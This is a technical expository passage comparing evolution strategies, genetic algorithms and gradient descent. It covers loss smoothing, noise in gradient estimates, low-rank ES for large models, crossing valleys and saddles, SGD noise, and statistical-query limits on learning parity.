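In this example, the minimum of the smoothed loss happens to be the minimum of the true loss. If we flip the ripple's sign, so that f(x) = x²/2 + 0.2 cos(10x), the point x = 0 becomes a local maximum with a loss of 0.2. The true minima are at about ±0.30, with a loss of −0.15. With σ = 0.3, the smoothed loss still has its only minimum at 0, so ES settles there. This does minimise the average loss of the scattered copies, which is 0.047 around 0 and 0.088 around 0.30. But anyone who then uses only the central vector gets one of the worst points in the neighbourhood.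 Lehman, Chen and colleagues produced the same effect on a two-dimensional landscape in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2018).

### The algorithm and its noise

A computer can't average over all possible perturbations, so each ES step scores a sample of randomly perturbed copies of θ. The algorithm normalizes the scores, for example by subtracting their average, and weights each perturbation by its normalized score. It then averages the weighted perturbations, divides by σ, and multiplies by a learning rate. It adds the result to θ, or subtracts it if the score is a loss.

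The normalization is needed because a constant added to every score multiplies the perturbations, which average to zero in theory but don't quite cancel in a finite sample. For the line at (0, 0), with three offspring and σ = 0.01, every loss is close to 17, and using the raw losses would add noise about 70 times as large as the gradient.

Salimans and colleagues normalized the scores by replacing them with their ranks. With ranks, the best and worst of three offspring count equally, so offspring B no longer dominates the step in the earlier example. Ranking limits the influence of outliers, but the step is no longer an exact estimate of the gradient of J.

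They also used mirrored sampling, which removes noise without changing the average step. It tests each perturbation together with its opposite and uses half the difference between the two scores. Offspring A, with the change (+0.6, −0.2), had a loss of 9.16. Its mirror image, (−0.6, +0.2), has a loss of 27.56. Half the difference is −9.2, exactly what the gradient predicts for A's change, although A's loss actually fell by only 7.84. The curvature raised both losses by the same amount, so its effect cancelled. As Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, all the even terms of the expansion cancel this way. ES still favours flat regions, because that preference comes from how the curvature changes from place to place, which is an odd term.

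The remaining noise depends on the number of parameters, d, and the number of mirrored pairs, P. Where the loss is close to linear or quadratic, one pair yields the vector ε(ε·g), where g is the gradient. Its average is g, and its average squared length is (d + 2)|g|². The average squared error is therefore (d + 1)|g|² for one pair and

(d + 1)|g|² / P

for P pairs. With a million parameters and 1,000 pairs, the error is about 32 times as long as the gradient itself. Perturbing every parameter at once doesn't avoid the cost of measuring each slope separately, since an error as small as the gradient still takes about as many pairs as there are parameters. The advantage is that a much smaller sample already gives a step that is right on average.

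A large number of parameters, d, does not necessarily make the problem harder. Salimans and colleagues consider a linear model in which every input is duplicated. This doubles the number of parameters, but ES behaves exactly as before once σ and the learning rate are rescaled. The error formula weights all directions equally, including those in which an error does no harm.

### The results of 2017

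Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2017 that evolution strategies, which were decades old, could compete with gradient-based reinforcement learning. Much of their contribution was engineering. The parallel workers shared their random seeds in advance, so each could reconstruct the others' perturbations and had to send only one number, its score. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

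ES scored higher than the published results of A3C, a gradient-based method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lower on the other 28. ES trained for an hour on 720 cores, and A3C trained for a day. They used similar amounts of computation, but ES used about three times as many game frames. On simulated robots, ES needed up to eight times as much experience as TRPO, another gradient-based method, to reach the same performance on the harder tasks, but less than a third as much on a swimming task. Some humanoids trained with ES learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with TRPO.

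These results didn't show how closely ES followed the gradient, because the exact gradient isn't available in reinforcement learning. In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) therefore tested ES on handwritten digit recognition, where backpropagation can compute the exact gradient. Their network had 3.27 million parameters. At each step they estimated the gradient from 10,000 offspring with σ = 0.002 and compared the estimate with the exact gradient on the same batch of 50 images.

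The correlation averaged only 3.9%, but the network trained with ES still classified 96.99% of the test digits correctly after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for SGD. The error formula also gives 3.9% if we count the offspring as 5,000 mirrored pairs. With that correlation, the noise in each step is about 26 times as long as the signal. As in hill climbing, the noise partly cancels over many steps. If the gradient stayed constant, the accumulated signal would be as long as the accumulated noise after about 650 steps. SGD's directions are also noisy, with a correlation of only 39% between gradients from two different batches.

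Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to SGD until its steps had the same correlation with the exact gradient as those of ES. The two learning curves were almost identical. Even their small fluctuations matched, so these must have come from the choice of images. Because noisy SGD takes much less computation than ES, they used it to predict how ES would do over 40,000 steps. The predicted accuracy was 98.39% at a correlation of 4% and 98.99% at a correlation of 20%, compared with 99.11% for ordinary SGD. ES needed about 274,000 offspring per step to reach a correlation of 20%. At this small mutation scale, on this task, ES was therefore a noisy form of SGD that took far more computation, and there is no reason to expect it to reach anything that noisy SGD would not.

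Scoring each offspring on its own random images instead of a shared batch raised accuracy after 2,000 steps from 96.99% to 97.44% and made the learning curve smoother than SGD's. With this change, each step used a much broader sample of the training data.

### Is ES only a finite-difference method?

A finite-difference method estimates a slope by making a small change and seeing how the score responds. Salimans and colleagues noted that ES can be read in this way. Since ε averages to zero, subtracting the score at the centre makes no difference to the expected step:

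∇J(θ) = E[(f(θ + σε) − f(θ)) ε]/σ.

Each term is the measured change in a random direction, multiplied by that direction.

Lehman and colleagues object that ES optimizes something different from what traditional finite differences measure. Finite differences use tiny changes to find the slope at one point. ES improves the average score of a whole cloud of perturbed copies, whose spread σ is fixed and need not be tiny. Because ES can't shrink the cloud to fit a promising but narrow region, it tends towards regions where perturbed copies also do well.

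In reply, Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that the distinction fades as the number of parameters grows. Their finite-difference formula also uses random perturbations, but divides each term by the squared length of the perturbation. With many parameters, the perturbations all have nearly the same length, so this division rescales the step by a nearly constant factor. For d parameters, the average length is about σ√d and the standard deviation is about 0.7σ. In a network with 167,000 parameters and σ = 0.02, these are about 8.17 and 0.014.

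The proof is sound, but it compares ES with finite differences that use perturbations of the same size. If σ is large, both formulas estimate the gradient of the smoothed objective, and neither gives the slope at the centre. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the shared result approximates the ordinary gradient only if σ is small. They suspect that ES works well only in that case. The image of a cloud is also slightly misleading, because in high dimensions the copies form a thin shell, with practically none near the centre the search is supposed to improve.

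The remaining dispute is over how small σ must be. Sarkar and colleagues proved that as networks grow, the ES step converges to the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, so that the length of the perturbations shrinks towards zero. If σ shrinks at exactly this rate, effects of changing curvature can remain. If it shrinks more slowly, there are smooth losses on which the step grows without limit. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the parameter vector and its gradient don't get longer as the network grows, and it gives a rate for σ as networks grow rather than a threshold for a particular network. In the digit experiment, the perturbations were about 3.6 long, and ES still followed the gradient closely.

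Lehman and colleagues found evidence that σ matters in a realistic task, the simulated humanoid. They trained networks of about 167,000 parameters by ES, by a genetic algorithm (GA) and by TRPO, and chose solutions that scored about 6,000. They then perturbed ten solutions from each method 1,000 times, with σ = 0.02, and averaged each perturbed network's score over 100 trials. They measured robustness as the median score of the perturbed networks divided by the score of the original.

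The ES solutions were significantly more robust than the others. The GA solutions remained less robust even under the much smaller perturbations used to train them (σ = 0.00224). The GA could not have trained with σ = 0.02, because mutations that large too rarely preserved what the network had learned. A GA is also under less pressure to find robust regions, because one excellent offspring is enough for progress, whereas ES requires a good average across offspring.

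This supports the view that ES at σ = 0.02 does more than estimate the slope at a point. If it had only followed the ordinary gradient, there would be no obvious reason for its solutions to tolerate the same kind of disturbance it was trained with. However, the test compares whole methods, which differ in more than σ. TRPO never perturbs parameters at random, yet its solutions were more robust than the GA's, so some of the variation has another cause. Running ES on the same task at several mutation scales would better isolate the effect of σ, but randomness in the humanoid's scores would hide the effect of very small perturbations. It is also unclear whether networks that tolerate changes to their parameters perform better when their surroundings change.

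### Low-rank perturbations for large models

For a network with billions of parameters, even generating the perturbations becomes a problem. Most parameters are in large matrices, and a standard ES needs a different random matrix of the same size for every perturbed copy of the network. Moving these numbers through memory takes far longer than the arithmetic.

Sarkar and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, it draws one random number for each row of the matrix and one for each column, and perturbs each entry by the product of its row's number and its column's number. This perturbation has rank one, and for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns it needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All copies can share one large multiplication by the original matrix, and each adds its own correction, which takes little compute. With large populations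 and a billion parameters, training was about a hundred times faster than with standard ES and reached up to 91% of the speed of just running the model. Adding up many rank-one perturbations produces a step that isn't restricted to rank one, so the search can still move the matrix in any direction.

The researchers used it to train a small language model that works entirely in 8-bit integers, a design chosen because ES needs no derivatives. With about a million copies per step, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model that SGD trained on batches of the same size. ES used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models also had different architectures, so the result shows that ES can train a language model from scratch but doesn't show that it is the better search. (Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned much larger models for reasoning,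 where the natural comparison is with gradient-based reinforcement learning.)

The products of random numbers no longer follow a bell curve, but EGGROLL weights them as if they did. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that on a quadratic loss, the average step is still exactly the gradient for any rank and any σ. On other surfaces, the average step contains the usual bias toward flatness plus an extra term proportional to σ² divided by the rank. This term need not be the gradient of any function, so the search may not be descending any objective. The paper gives an example with a 2 × 2 matrix and σ = 1 in which rank-one perturbations push the search away from a true optimum, while rank-two perturbations bring it back.

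This seems to matter little for large models. Rank-one perturbations make the estimate noisier, but the variance rises by only 0.098% for a matrix of width 4,096. In small blocks of a real language model, the average of 8,192 rank-one directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation. The noise formula predicts roughly that figure from sampling error alone, so any systematic difference is probably small. Raising the rank from one to eight did not reliably improve training, but increasing σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70–100% in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

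Kaya and Hashemi also proposed replacing the mirrored pairs with LOO-ROLL, a variant that scores each perturbation once and subtracts the average score of all the other copies. For the same number of evaluations, this roughly halves the squared error of the estimated gradient, because every evaluation tests a new direction. However, when both methods took the same number of steps with the same number of evaluations, the differences in final performance were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. LOO-ROLL did better when it used fewer evaluations per step and took more steps in the same time. On a test of grade-school mathematics, this raised the share of questions that a model with 8 billion parameters answered correctly from 65.9% to 80.0%.

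## Valleys, plateaus and linked parameters: what each search can cross

On a smooth slope, selection among small mutations moves in the same direction, on average, as gradient descent. The two searches differ most where the slope is zero or misleading. Their behavior there depends on how far from the current point they test, and on whether they follow the slope at one point, the average result of many trials, or the best single trial.

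### Valleys and gaps

Lehman and colleagues compared ES with plain slope-following on five fitness landscapes with only two parameters each. The slope-following method estimated the slope by finite differences, using tiny changes to the parameters.

| Landscape | Shape | ES with a large σ | ES with a smaller σ | Slope-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | A hill with a hole of zero fitness at the top | 0.16: settles over the hole | 0.04: keeps its distance from the hole; 0.002: stays at its edge | Stays at the edge |
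| Narrowing Path | A rising path that gets narrower | 0.12: stops early | Gets further as σ falls | Reaches the end |
| Fleeting Peaks | Small peaks on the way to a high one | 0.16: passes them all | 0.048: stuck on the last small peak; 0.002: stuck on the first | Stuck on a small peak |
| Gradient Gap | A slope interrupted by a strip of zero fitness | 0.18: crosses | Stops at the gap | Stops at the gap |
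| Gradient Cliff | The same slope with nothing beyond it | 0.18: stays on the slope | Stops at the edge | Stops at the edge |

Whether ES crosses a gap depends on σ and on the fitness beyond the gap, as a one-parameter version shows. Suppose fitness equals x, except between 1 and 1.1, where it is zero. With σ = 0.18, the average fitness of the perturbed copies keeps rising as their centre moves right, so ES crosses the gap. With σ = 0.05, the average peaks at about x = 0.90, and ES stops there. If fitness is zero everywhere beyond 1, as on the cliff, ES with σ = 0.18 stops at about 0.76, because copies that land past the edge score zero.

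Lehman and colleagues note that a GA can also cross a gap when there is something better on the other side. It can cross some gaps that ES can't. For example, if the gap runs from 1 to 1.15, ES with σ = 0.18 stops at about 0.82, where 13% of its copies fall into the gap and only 3% land beyond it. A GA with the same σ climbs to the edge of the gap. From there, about one mutation in five lands on the far side and beats its parent, and the GA needs only one such mutation to cross.

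Momentum can also carry gradient descent across a gap. With a momentum of 0.8, each step includes 80% of the previous one, so on a steady slope the steps grow to five times their normal length. If the slope then disappears, the search continues for another 20 normal step lengths. In the experiments, a momentum of 0.8 or more carried the slope-follower across the gap, but on the cliff landscape it carried the search further into the region of zero fitness. Momentum depends only on the slopes already passed, whereas ES and the GA use scores from points on the other side.

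The Narrowing Path shows the drawback of a large σ. With σ = 0.12 and the search centred on a sharp-edged path, 68% of copies land on the path where it is 0.24 wide, but only 20% do where it is 0.06 wide. Moving forward then lowers the average score, even though fitness on the path is still rising. Gradient descent doesn't have this problem, because it only needs the path to exist at its current point. If a good solution needs precise parameter values, a search wide enough to cross valleys may be unable to reach it.

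### Plateaus and lucky jumps

Gradient descent stops on a plateau, and random batches don't help if the loss on every single example is flat.

Random mutation can find the edge of a plateau by luck. If the better region begins 3σ away in one direction, a single mutation reaches it with probability 0.00135, and at least one of 30 mutations does so about 4% of the time. If two independent parameters must both move by 3σ, the probability that a single mutation succeeds falls to about two in a million.

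These figures assume that every mutation starts from the same point. This is true of ES when all copies score the same, because subtracting the average score leaves a step of zero. With 30 copies per step, ES so needs about 17 steps, or 510 evaluations, for an even chance of finding a region 3σ away in one direction. A GA that accepts ties moves after every neutral mutation, and these moves add up. If it tests one offspring at a time, it reaches the same region within 30 mutations about half the time. When two parameters must both move by 3σ, its chance within 30 mutations is still at least 8%, compared with about one in 18,000 for 30 mutations from a fixed point.

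Drift is much less useful when many parameters must change at once. Suppose 20 independent parameters must all move 3σ in the right direction. However long the GA drifts, each parameter is on the right side of its starting value only half the time. The chance that all 20 are on the right side at a given moment is below one in a million, and the GA gets no signal when only 19 are.

### Linked parameters

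A thought experiment about protecting part of a network from training shows a different kind of obstacle. The network contains two identical modules and a step that passes on their output if they agree and otherwise produces useless output. A mutation that would improve one module breaks the agreement, and random mutation is very unlikely to make the same change to both. The modules therefore look safe from a genetic algorithm, but gradient descent can change both at once.

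A loss with two parameters, a and b, captures the idea:

L(a, b) = ((a + b)/2 − 1)² + 100(a − b)².

The first term is lowest when the average of a and b is 1. The second penalises any difference between a and b. At (0, 0) the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−1, −1), so gradient descent raises both parameters equally and the penalty stays at zero. If only a changes, the loss is 1 − a + 100.25a², which is below 1 only while a is between 0 and about 0.01. Changing a alone can lower the loss by at most about 0.0025, whereas changing both parameters to 1 lowers it to 0.

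The combining step must be differentiable for this to work. If it required exact equality, the loss would jump as soon as a and b differed, leaving no gradient to follow. Some tolerance, or a smooth penalty for disagreement, leaves a narrow valley along which both parameters can move.

Gradient descent moves along this valley less easily than the example suggests. The curvature is 1 along the line a = b and 400 across it. From a point exactly on the line, a step size η of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. If a and b differ at all, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − 400η, so the search is stable only if η is below 0.005. With η = 0.1, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error, grows to around 1 in ten steps. With η = 0.0025, the difference disappears in one step, but covering 99% of the distance to the minimum takes about 1,840 steps. In a real network the valley would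 probably also curve, so each straight step would leave it slightly.

The GA is less restricted if it mutates both parameters at once. About 9% of mutations from (0, 0) lower the loss with σ = 0.1, rising to about 25% with σ = 0.01 and 45% with σ = 0.001. As mutations shrink, the average successful one follows the gradient, as on any smooth surface, and so raises both parameters together. The modules are therefore protected only from mutations that are large or that change one parameter at a time.

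The GA is still much slower than gradient descent when there are many linked pairs. Suppose a network has 1,000 such pairs and their losses add up. The step limit for gradient descent is the same as for one pair, since the largest curvature is still 400. But the effective rank is now about 1,000, so by Whitelam's formula hill climbing is about 6,300 times slower than gradient descent, compared with 6.3 times for one pair.

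### Changes that help only in combination

It might seem that gradient descent could miss an improvement that requires two changes together, because each slope describes a change to one parameter alone. To first order, this can't happen if the loss is differentiable. For small changes δa and δb, the loss changes by approximately

(slope for a) × δa + (slope for b) × δb.

If both slopes are zero, the sum is zero for every combination of δa and δb, so two changes with no first-order effect separately also have none together.

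The argument leaves out second-order effects. For example, a network with one input and two weights in a row, a and b, outputs ab times its input. If the loss is (1 − ab)², then at (0, 0) changing either weight alone has no effect, because the other is still zero, but raising both lowers the loss. The gradient there is zero, and the point is a saddle, because the loss curves down along the line a = b and up along a = −b.

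A GA leaves this saddle at once, because the half of small mutations that move a and b in the same direction lower the loss. Gradient descent needs a slight displacement to escape. If a and b both start at 0.000001 and the step size is 0.05, they grow by about 10% per step and reach 0.5 after about 140 steps. Engineers initialise networks with random weights partly to avoid such exact symmetries.

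With three weights in a row and a loss of (1 − abc)², the origin is much flatter. Starting at 0.000001, gradient descent with the same step size needs about ten million steps, because the slope is now proportional to the square of the weights. Half of all small mutations still reduce the loss, but only by an amount proportional to σ³. Both searches can get past the saddle in principle, but gradient descent can take so long that it cannot reach the better state in practice.

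### What many dimensions change

Dauphin (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argues that saddle points are a greater difficulty for large networks than poor local minima. The usual picture of a search trapped in a valley comes from drawings with one or two parameters. A point is a minimum only if the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat point with 100 parameters would be a minimum about once in 10³⁰ cases. Real curvatures aren't independent, so this only illustrates why minima become rarer as parameters are added. Dauphin adds that the saddles are surrounded by high-error plateaus, which can slow training so much that it appears to have reached a minimum.

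Gradient descent can still get stuck in poor minima. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich, 2022) cites earlier work in which gradient descent on two-layer networks without spare neurons quite often ended in local minima.

Extra dimensions also provide ways around barriers. If two networks start from different random weights, a straight line between their trained parameters usually crosses a region of high loss. Since 2018, researchers have found curved or bent paths between such networks along which the loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found such paths between small language models of roughly 30 million parameters. They first rearranged one model's internal parts to match the other's as closely as possible, without changing what it computed.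 On the straight line, the loss then rose 0.18 to 0.45 above the level expected from the endpoints, depending on the dataset and optimizer. Replacing the line with two segments and training the point where they met reduced the rise to between 0.01 and 0.06.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found low-loss paths between two networks, both for an image generator and for a model that matches images with text. Their method moves one network towards the other a few layers at a time and retrains after each move. Moving all layers at once failed, and so did retraining with plain SGD instead of Adam. The distance to the target did not fall exactly to zero in every layer, so this is somewhat weaker evidence than a complete path would be.

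A barrier in a small system may disappear when the system has more parameters. Zhang, Kim and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide two-layer network, the zero-loss solutions that satisfy one optimizer's built-in constraint on the weights form a single connected set. They also constructed a problem for a network with only two hidden neurons in which AdamW and Muon favour solutions in separate regions, and every continuous path between these regions passes through a point with a loss of at least 0.5.

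The existence of a path doesn't mean a search will take it. The researchers knew both endpoints and trained the path to connect them. A network at one end has no gradient pointing along a level path to the other, and a GA could only drift along it by chance. How far a search moves the parameters is a poor guide to how well the solution performs. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), ES moved a language model's parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, did, although the two reached similar accuracy on single tasks.

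Small changes to a network's parameters can determine which solution gradient descent reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image classifier on identical batches, but slightly changed the parameters of one copy. Changing a single weight at the start produced a high barrier on the straight line between the trained networks. The effect was much smaller when they made the change after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had an effect. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, and the networks' internal representations also differed.

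Starting from a trained network generally made the outcome more stable, but in some tests with the language models BERT and OLMo, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more sensitive to small changes. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers only along straight lines between networks, so low-loss curves may still connect them.

### How noise and long steps let SGD leave a basin

Real training uses noisy gradients and steps of finite length, and either can take gradient descent out of a basin. Many descriptions instead assume tiny steps along the exact gradient, in which case the search can never leave.

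Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, show that noise smooths the loss much as the perturbations in ES do. Let y be the point that an exact gradient step would reach. Because the batch gradient contains an error ω, SGD actually lands at y − ηω and measures the next gradient there. Averaged over the error, the next exact-step point is

y − η × gradient of E[f(y − ηω)].

SGD approximately descends the average loss over a cloud of nearby parameter values, whose size is the step size times the gradient noise. On a spiky one-parameter loss, runs without noise got stuck in many different dips, moderate noise brought every run close to the main minimum, and too much noise produced a random walk. Reducing the noise in stages brought the runs even closer to the minimum.

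Because SGD averages slopes instead of scores, this smoothing doesn't help on a plateau or at a jump in the loss. As with ES, it can also lead the search to the wrong place. *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (2022) tests noisy descent on x² + 10x sin(x), whose lowest points are near x = ±4.7, where the loss is about −25. Plain gradient descent mostly got stuck in poor minima, and noise helped the search escape. But with strong smoothing, the search approaches x = 0, the minimum of x², where the original loss is 0.

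Stochastic gradient descent can escape a sharp minimum very quickly. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) trained models with full-batch gradient descent until they had nearly converged, then switched to random batches with the same step size. Within 10 steps, every model tested had moved to a region of high loss. In a linear approximation, the loss grows by a constant factor per step, so the escape time depends only on the logarithm of the barrier's height, not on the number of parameters. A genetic algorithm that never accepts a worse score has to cross the barrier in a single jump.

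Long steps can have a similar effect without any noise. Mohtashami and colleagues trained an image classifier with a step size of 0.001 until it was near a minimum, then continued training with the full dataset in every step. The classifier kept heading toward that minimum when they left the step size unchanged, but when they raised it to 0.01, the loss rose sharply and the parameters moved to a different part of the landscape. The parameters continued in the new direction even after the researchers reduced the step size again.

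Adding noise only partly made up for taking shorter steps. When the researchers used each batch ten times in a row to keep the noise high with short steps, the final network improved but was still worse than one trained with the larger step size.

They also proved that long steps can take gradient descent from a local minimum to the global one, but only under strict conditions. The local minimum must be sharp, and the surrounding surface must be gentler and slope towards the global minimum. The rippled bowl from the previous section, x²/2 − 0.2 cos(10x), violates these conditions. Its global minimum has a curvature of 21, while the two outermost local minima, which have the highest loss, have a curvature of only about 10. Long steps favour wide minima, which don't necessarily have low loss. With a step size of 0.15, gradient descent can settle only in the two outermost minima, because all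 the others are too sharp.

How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of training. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) found that on simple networks, shortening the steps often changed the path only slightly. In their theory, finite steps stay close to the continuous downhill path unless the surface around it curves strongly downwards, which makes small errors grow exponentially. They showed that this curvature is limited along the path for common types of network that start with weights near zero.

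The effect of batch noise also depends on whether the network sees the data more than once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (*Beyond Implicit Bias*, 2023) found that with repeated passes, noisier runs often ended in better solutions. With a single pass, which is common for large language models, less noise gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. When they reduced the noise partway through a run, the loss soon followed the curve of a run with low noise from the start. The earlier noise had apparently not led the network into a separate, worse basin.

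Vyas and colleagues compared the losses and outputs of these runs but not their parameters, so the runs may have ended at different points in parameter space. Even so, their results are a reason not to assume that noise determines what a large language model learns just because it can move a small classifier out of a sharp minimum.

### When a population's mean cannot leave its peak

Step length also limits where a population can go under the breeder's equation. Ridenhour also proved in November 2026 that a population's mean can be confined to a region around a peak. The region must be bounded, log fitness must stay above a certain level throughout it, and the peak must be its only point of zero slope. If the genetic variance in every direction stays below 2/L, where L now bounds the curvature throughout the region, the mean can't leave, because log fitness never drops below its starting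 value anywhere along such a short step and the ground outside is lower. The mean then converges to the peak, provided that genetic variation doesn't run out too quickly.

Ridenhour's example has two traits and two peaks. The second trait is 1 at one peak and 4 at the other, with a saddle between them at 2. Around the peak at 4, L is about 185, so the theorem guarantees confinement if the variance is below about 0.011. A population that starts with a trait value of 4.70 and a variance of 0.010 overshoots to about 3.84 and then settles at 4. With a variance of 0.043, it jumps to about 1.07 in one generation and settles at 1, the lower peak, where log fitness is 37 instead of 64. The theorem's limit is conservative, because no jump between these two regions is possible until the variance is about three times that limit.

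The same mathematics applies to ES, with the learning rate times σ² in place of the genetic variance. The surface is then the smoothed one, which may have no valley, so ES with a large σ can cross Lehman's gap without any single long jump. The theorem assumes that the surface stays fixed and that the sample is large enough to remove random error. Changing σ during the search changes the smoothed surface, and a finite sample adds noise that might eventually move the mean out of the region. In a living population, a few individuals can also cross a valley while the mean stays behind.

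## Proven limits on what each search can learn

A landscape with two parameters can show that a search gets stuck, but not that every other way of building the system would also fail. Computer scientists have proved results of this stronger kind. They ask whether a search can learn every function in a class using polynomial resources, meaning resources that grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem with n inputs, the search could take n² steps but not 2ⁿ.

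### Valiant's model of evolution

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats an organism as a function that responds to n conditions, each either true or false. An ideal function gives the best response to every combination of conditions. The organism scores 1 when its response matches the ideal and −1 when it doesn't, and its performance is its average score over the situations it meets.

In each generation, a mutation procedure produces a polynomial number of variants, and each variant's score is based on a limited sample of experiences. If any variants beat the parent by at least a small tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the successor is one of those that score about the same as the parent. A class of functions is evolvable if some mutation procedure gets close to every ideal function in the class, from any starting point, in a polynomial number of generations.

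Valiant proved that rules such as "respond only if conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold" are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one condition. This is one possible path:

| Rule | Correct responses | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always respond | 1/8 | −0.75 |
| Respond if 4 holds | 1/2 | 0 |
| Respond if 1 holds | 5/8 | 0.25 |
| Respond if 1 and 2 hold | 7/8 | 0.75 |
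| Respond if 1, 2 and 3 hold | 1 | 1 |

Condition 4 is irrelevant, but adding it helps at first because the organism was responding far too often. With n conditions there are only about n² possible mutations at each step, so a moderately large population can try them all.

### What selection can measure

Selection in this model depends only on average scores, never on a single experience. A statistical query is a request for such an average. The learner names a property of the labelled examples, such as "the first condition holds and the right response is yes", and receives the share of examples that have it, to within some tolerance. In a correlational statistical query, which is more limited, the learner proposes a rule and learns only how well it agrees with the right answers on average.

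Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can learn efficiently from correlational queries. One direction is easy, because a learner that can query correlations can simulate selection. For the other direction, *Robustness of Evolvability* describes a mutation procedure that contains a complete learning program. To test whether a rule's correlation exceeds a threshold, the procedure creates a mutant that follows the rule on a small share of occasions. The mutant takes over only if the correlation is high enough, so its success or failure records the result in the genome. Once the genome holds all the results, a final mutation installs the finished rule. No known organism mutates like this, so the proof shows what selection could achieve with an ideal mutation procedure, and real evolution may achieve much less.

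The equivalence holds under several changes to the model. Feldman showed that it doesn't depend on the exact selection rule, and *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extended it to ideal functions that change over time.

The choice of loss affects what selection can learn. Suppose a rule can hedge by giving an answer h between −1 and 1 when the right answer y is −1 or 1. The linear loss |h − y| equals 1 − hy, so its average depends only on the correlation between h and y. The quadratic loss (h − y)² equals 1 − 2hy + h², where h² depends only on the inputs. Adding the losses of a rule and its opposite cancels the terms with y and leaves 2 + 2h², so selection can also measure how common various inputs are. Feldman proved that under quadratic loss, or any other loss for which the losses of a rule and its opposite don't sum to a constant, evolution can learn everything that is learnable from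 general statistical queries.

This matters only when the mutation procedure has to work for every distribution of inputs, since a procedure designed for one known distribution doesn't need to measure it. Under Leslie Valiant's original scoring, even some simple classes of functions then cannot be evolved. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) lists linear separators among them, rules that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. But Paul Valiant showed that if the outputs are real numbers instead of yes or no, a single procedure can evolve all linear functions, for every input distribution and every convex (bowl-shaped) loss.

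### Parity and the missing signal

A gradient is also an average over examples. For squared error, the slope for one parameter is the average of 2(f − y)g, where f is the network's output, y is the right answer, and g is the rate at which f changes with the parameter. The right answers affect the slope only through the average of y times g, which is a correlational query about g.

Parity is the standard example of a function that such averages can't reveal. Each input is a list of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in a secret subset. If a learner guesses the wrong subset, at least one bit belongs to one subset but not the other, and flipping that bit changes whether the guess agrees with the label. The inputs therefore form pairs, with one agreement and one disagreement in each, so every wrong guess is correct exactly half the time. With 50 bits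 there are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, and a guess that is wrong about one bit scores no better than one that is wrong about all of them.

A network's gradient has the same problem, even though the network doesn't have to guess whole subsets. For any function g, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of g². If g stays between −1 and 1, its typical correlation with a randomly chosen parity is at most 2^(−n/2), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for 50 bits. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is secret. Detecting the difference by averaging would take on the order of 10¹⁵ examples.

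*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general theorem that any statistical-query algorithm for learning arbitrary parities needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially small tolerance. Valiant concluded that parities are not evolvable under any representation.

Individual examples, however, can reveal the secret subset. If we write the bits as 0 and 1, a parity is a sum in which 1 + 1 = 0, so each example gives a linear equation. For three bits, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be 1 for the bits in the secret subset and 0 for the others. The input 110 with label 1 gives a₁ + a₂ = 1, and the input 111 with label 0 gives a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so a₃ must be 1. The input 011 with label 1 then gives a₂ = 0, and therefore a₁ = 1. For 50 bits, a little over 50 random examples are usually enough, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

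This method is fragile because adding equations together also adds up any errors in their labels. With noisy labels, the fastest known algorithm takes less than exponential but more than polynomial time.

Parity is also hard only for certain input distributions. If each bit is independently +1 nine times out of ten, a guess that is wrong about one bit has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and a guess that is wrong about two bits has a correlation of 0.64. Selection and gradient descent can both make gradual progress in this case.

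### When a gradient reveals single examples

Whether gradient descent shares evolution's limits depends on how precisely it measures the gradient. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, analysed SGD with b examples per batch and each slope rounded to a multiple of ρ, on a scale from −1 to 1. They proved two main results:

- If bρ² is large compared with the logarithm of the number of parameters times the number of steps, SGD can learn nothing beyond what statistical queries allow.
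- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can emulate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples.

With ρ = 0.001, the emulation works for batches of up to 124 examples, while the restriction to statistical queries applies only to batches in the millions. It is unknown what SGD can learn with batch sizes in between.

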